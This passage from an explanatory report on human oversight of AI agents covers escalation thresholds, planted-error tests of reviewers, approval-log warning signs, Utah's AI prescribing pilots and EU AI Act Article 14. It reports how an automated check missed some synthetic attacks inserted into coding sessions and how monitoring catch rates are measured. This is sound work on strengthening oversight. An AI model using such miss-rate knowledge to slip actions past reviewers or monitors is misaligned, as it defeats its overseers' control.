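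Chatrath and colleagues didn't have people review the escalated cases in this study; they assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right. That may be generous, because cases an AI is unsure about are often hard for people too. If reviewers were right only 70% of the time, Sonnet 5 would still pass and GPT-5.4 would not. The 90% assumption also means that no amount of review could raise overall accuracy above 90%.

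The difference in staffing is also less exact than it looks. Systems tend to state the same few confidence levels, so the threshold can only move in steps and may send more cases to people than necessary. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five levels and passed only by escalating every case. Two other systems were equally accurate, but the one with more informative confidence needed review of 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for the other. A team choosing between agents should compare them at several accuracy targets.

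The study also shows why a threshold needs a safety margin. Chatrath and colleagues picked thresholds that only just met various targets on the first half of the cases, and 46% of those thresholds met their targets on the second half. When they aimed five points above each target, 95% did.

### How many planted errors a test needs

Because the borrowed catch rates range from about 15% to 76%, a team needs to measure its own. It can plant errors in the queue, as airports do with images of weapons, as long as approving one does no harm. Anthropic changed only the text its testers saw, so the dangerous command never ran. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar test for banks, in which the system blocks each planted action before it takes effect.

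A test is easiest to interpret when reviewers catch every planted error. If reviewers miss a share m of such errors, the chance that they catch all n is (1 − m)ⁿ, which is less than 5% when m is more than about 3/n. So if reviewers catch all 60 planted errors, we can say with 95% confidence that their miss rate is no more than about 5%. If they miss some, supporting the same claim requires more planted errors.

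| Errors missed | Planted errors needed to support a 95% catch rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 3 | 153 |

A clean test is hard to pass. Reviewers who catch 95% of errors have only about a one in twenty chance of catching 60 in a row, and they would need to catch 99.6% to have an 80% chance. Most teams will miss some of the planted errors and should estimate their catch rate instead. If that rate is around 70%, 80 planted errors give an estimate within about 10 percentage points, and 320 give one within about five.

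Testing each reviewer takes longer than testing the team as a whole. Airport screeners needed about 100 planted images each before their scores became reasonably reliable. If a team reviews 1,000 items a day and 2% of them are planted, a team of two would reach 100 each in 10 working days, but a team of 34 would need 170. A large team could give everyone a separate test instead, though people may look harder when they know they are being tested.

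The result also applies only to the kinds of error in the test. A reviewer who catches sixty planted deletions may still miss a leaked password. To support a claim of a 95% catch rate for each of five kinds of error, a team needs about 300 tests, 60 for each kind. It should also plant harmless actions that look odd, to measure false alarms.

Software that decides what to escalate needs a separate test, which takes no reviewer time. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's automated check by inserting synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Apollo had kept secret, the improved check caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. A team can also keep some test attacks secret so that it doesn't tune its software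 only to cases it already knows.

To find out how many ordinary mistakes the software lets through, someone has to read a random sample of the actions it approved, because synthetic attacks can't show this. If a careful auditor reads 3,000 of these actions and finds nothing wrong, the rate of bad actions among all those approved is probably below 0.1%, which could still mean 19 a day. At 10 minutes per action, the audit would take 500 hours.

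### Warning signs in the logs

Between tests, a team can check its approval records for signs that reviewers have stopped reading. The clearest sign is that reviews get steadily faster while the share of actions approved stays the same, although reviewers may also have become more skilled or the requests simpler. The share of very quick approvals is more informative than the average review time, because a few long reviews can hide hundreds that took two seconds. A reviewer who spends as long on a one-line request as on a two-page one is probably not reading the longer one.

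*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists several other figures to track, including how long requests have been waiting, how many each person approves per hour and how often reviewers overrule the agent. These are most useful together. If the queue grows and approvals per hour rise, reviewers may be rushing to clear it.

A high approval rate is hard to interpret unless the team knows roughly how many bad actions are in the queue. For example, if reviewers had the 97% approval rate of Claude Code's users, they would refuse only 30 actions in the queue of 1,000 with 180 bad ones. Even if all 30 refusals were correct, reviewers would catch only about 17% of the bad actions.

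Hsu and colleagues propose that banks use these records to classify their agents. Their scale has a level for agents whose every important action needs a person's approval. An agent would qualify for that level only if the records show that reviewers take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If reviewers approve by reflex, the bank would have to classify the agent as one that works on its own and asks for help when it is unsure. Their working draft sets no minimum review time or rejection rate.

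Such a rule could also encourage reviewers to reject a few harmless actions or leave requests open for a minute to make the records look better. A test with planted errors is harder to game, so a change in the logs is best treated as a reason to run one.

### What 100 clean prescriptions prove

In October 2026, Utah began a trial in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect, check decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then check a sample each week (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The trial lasts 12 months and is not a state endorsement of the technology (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

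The rule for planted errors also applies here. If physicians find no mistakes in the first 100 cases, the AI's error rate is probably below 3%. If they find none in 500, the limit falls to 0.6%. These limits assume that physicians notice every error. If they notice only a share k of the AI's errors, the limit after n cases with no mistakes found is about 3 ÷ (n × k).

| Cases with no error found | Highest plausible error rate if physicians notice every error | If they notice one in three |
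|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 9% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.7% |

Primary care doctors caught about a third of the errors when they checked AI-written replies to patients. Prescriptions from a short list of acne creams may be easier to check, but the trial would need to include planted errors to show this.

The last row of the table matches an earlier Utah trial, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that physicians check the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. That averages fewer than seven patients per drug, so physicians could find no errors in all 1,250 cases and still miss a serious problem with one of the less common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill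 pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's renewal recommendations in a small sample, so some cases may contain errors, although a disagreement is not always an AI error.

Reviewing in stages takes little of physicians' time. If each case takes five minutes, which is a guess, 500 acne cases would take about 42 hours. The protection also changes between stages, because physicians who approve prescriptions in advance can stop a bad one, while those who check later find it after the patient has received it.

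A weekly sample can detect a large change in quality but not a small one. If physicians checked 20 cases a week and noticed every error, they would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one in a week when the AI was wrong 5% of the time, and an 18% chance when it was wrong 1% of the time. Replacing the AI model would also make the earlier clean cases much weaker evidence. Under the scheme Hsu and colleagues propose for banks, a model change that could alter the agent's behaviour would normally cancel the earlier assessment.

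### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), the Act requires that overseers be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and override or reverse it. The paper adds that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do this at each decision. Article 14 sets no minimum review time or catch rate, so a company still has to work out its own staffing.

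The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk uses from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A company should check which date now applies to its system. Many coding agents fall outside the high-risk category.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two people to check a result only when an AI system identifies someone remotely from a face or another physical feature. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

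At 1,000 matches a day and 35 seconds per check, the rule would raise the number of reviewers needed from two to four. The second check would add less than a fully independent one, because both reviewers would compare the same two photographs, and a stranger who closely resembles the wanted person could easily fool them both.
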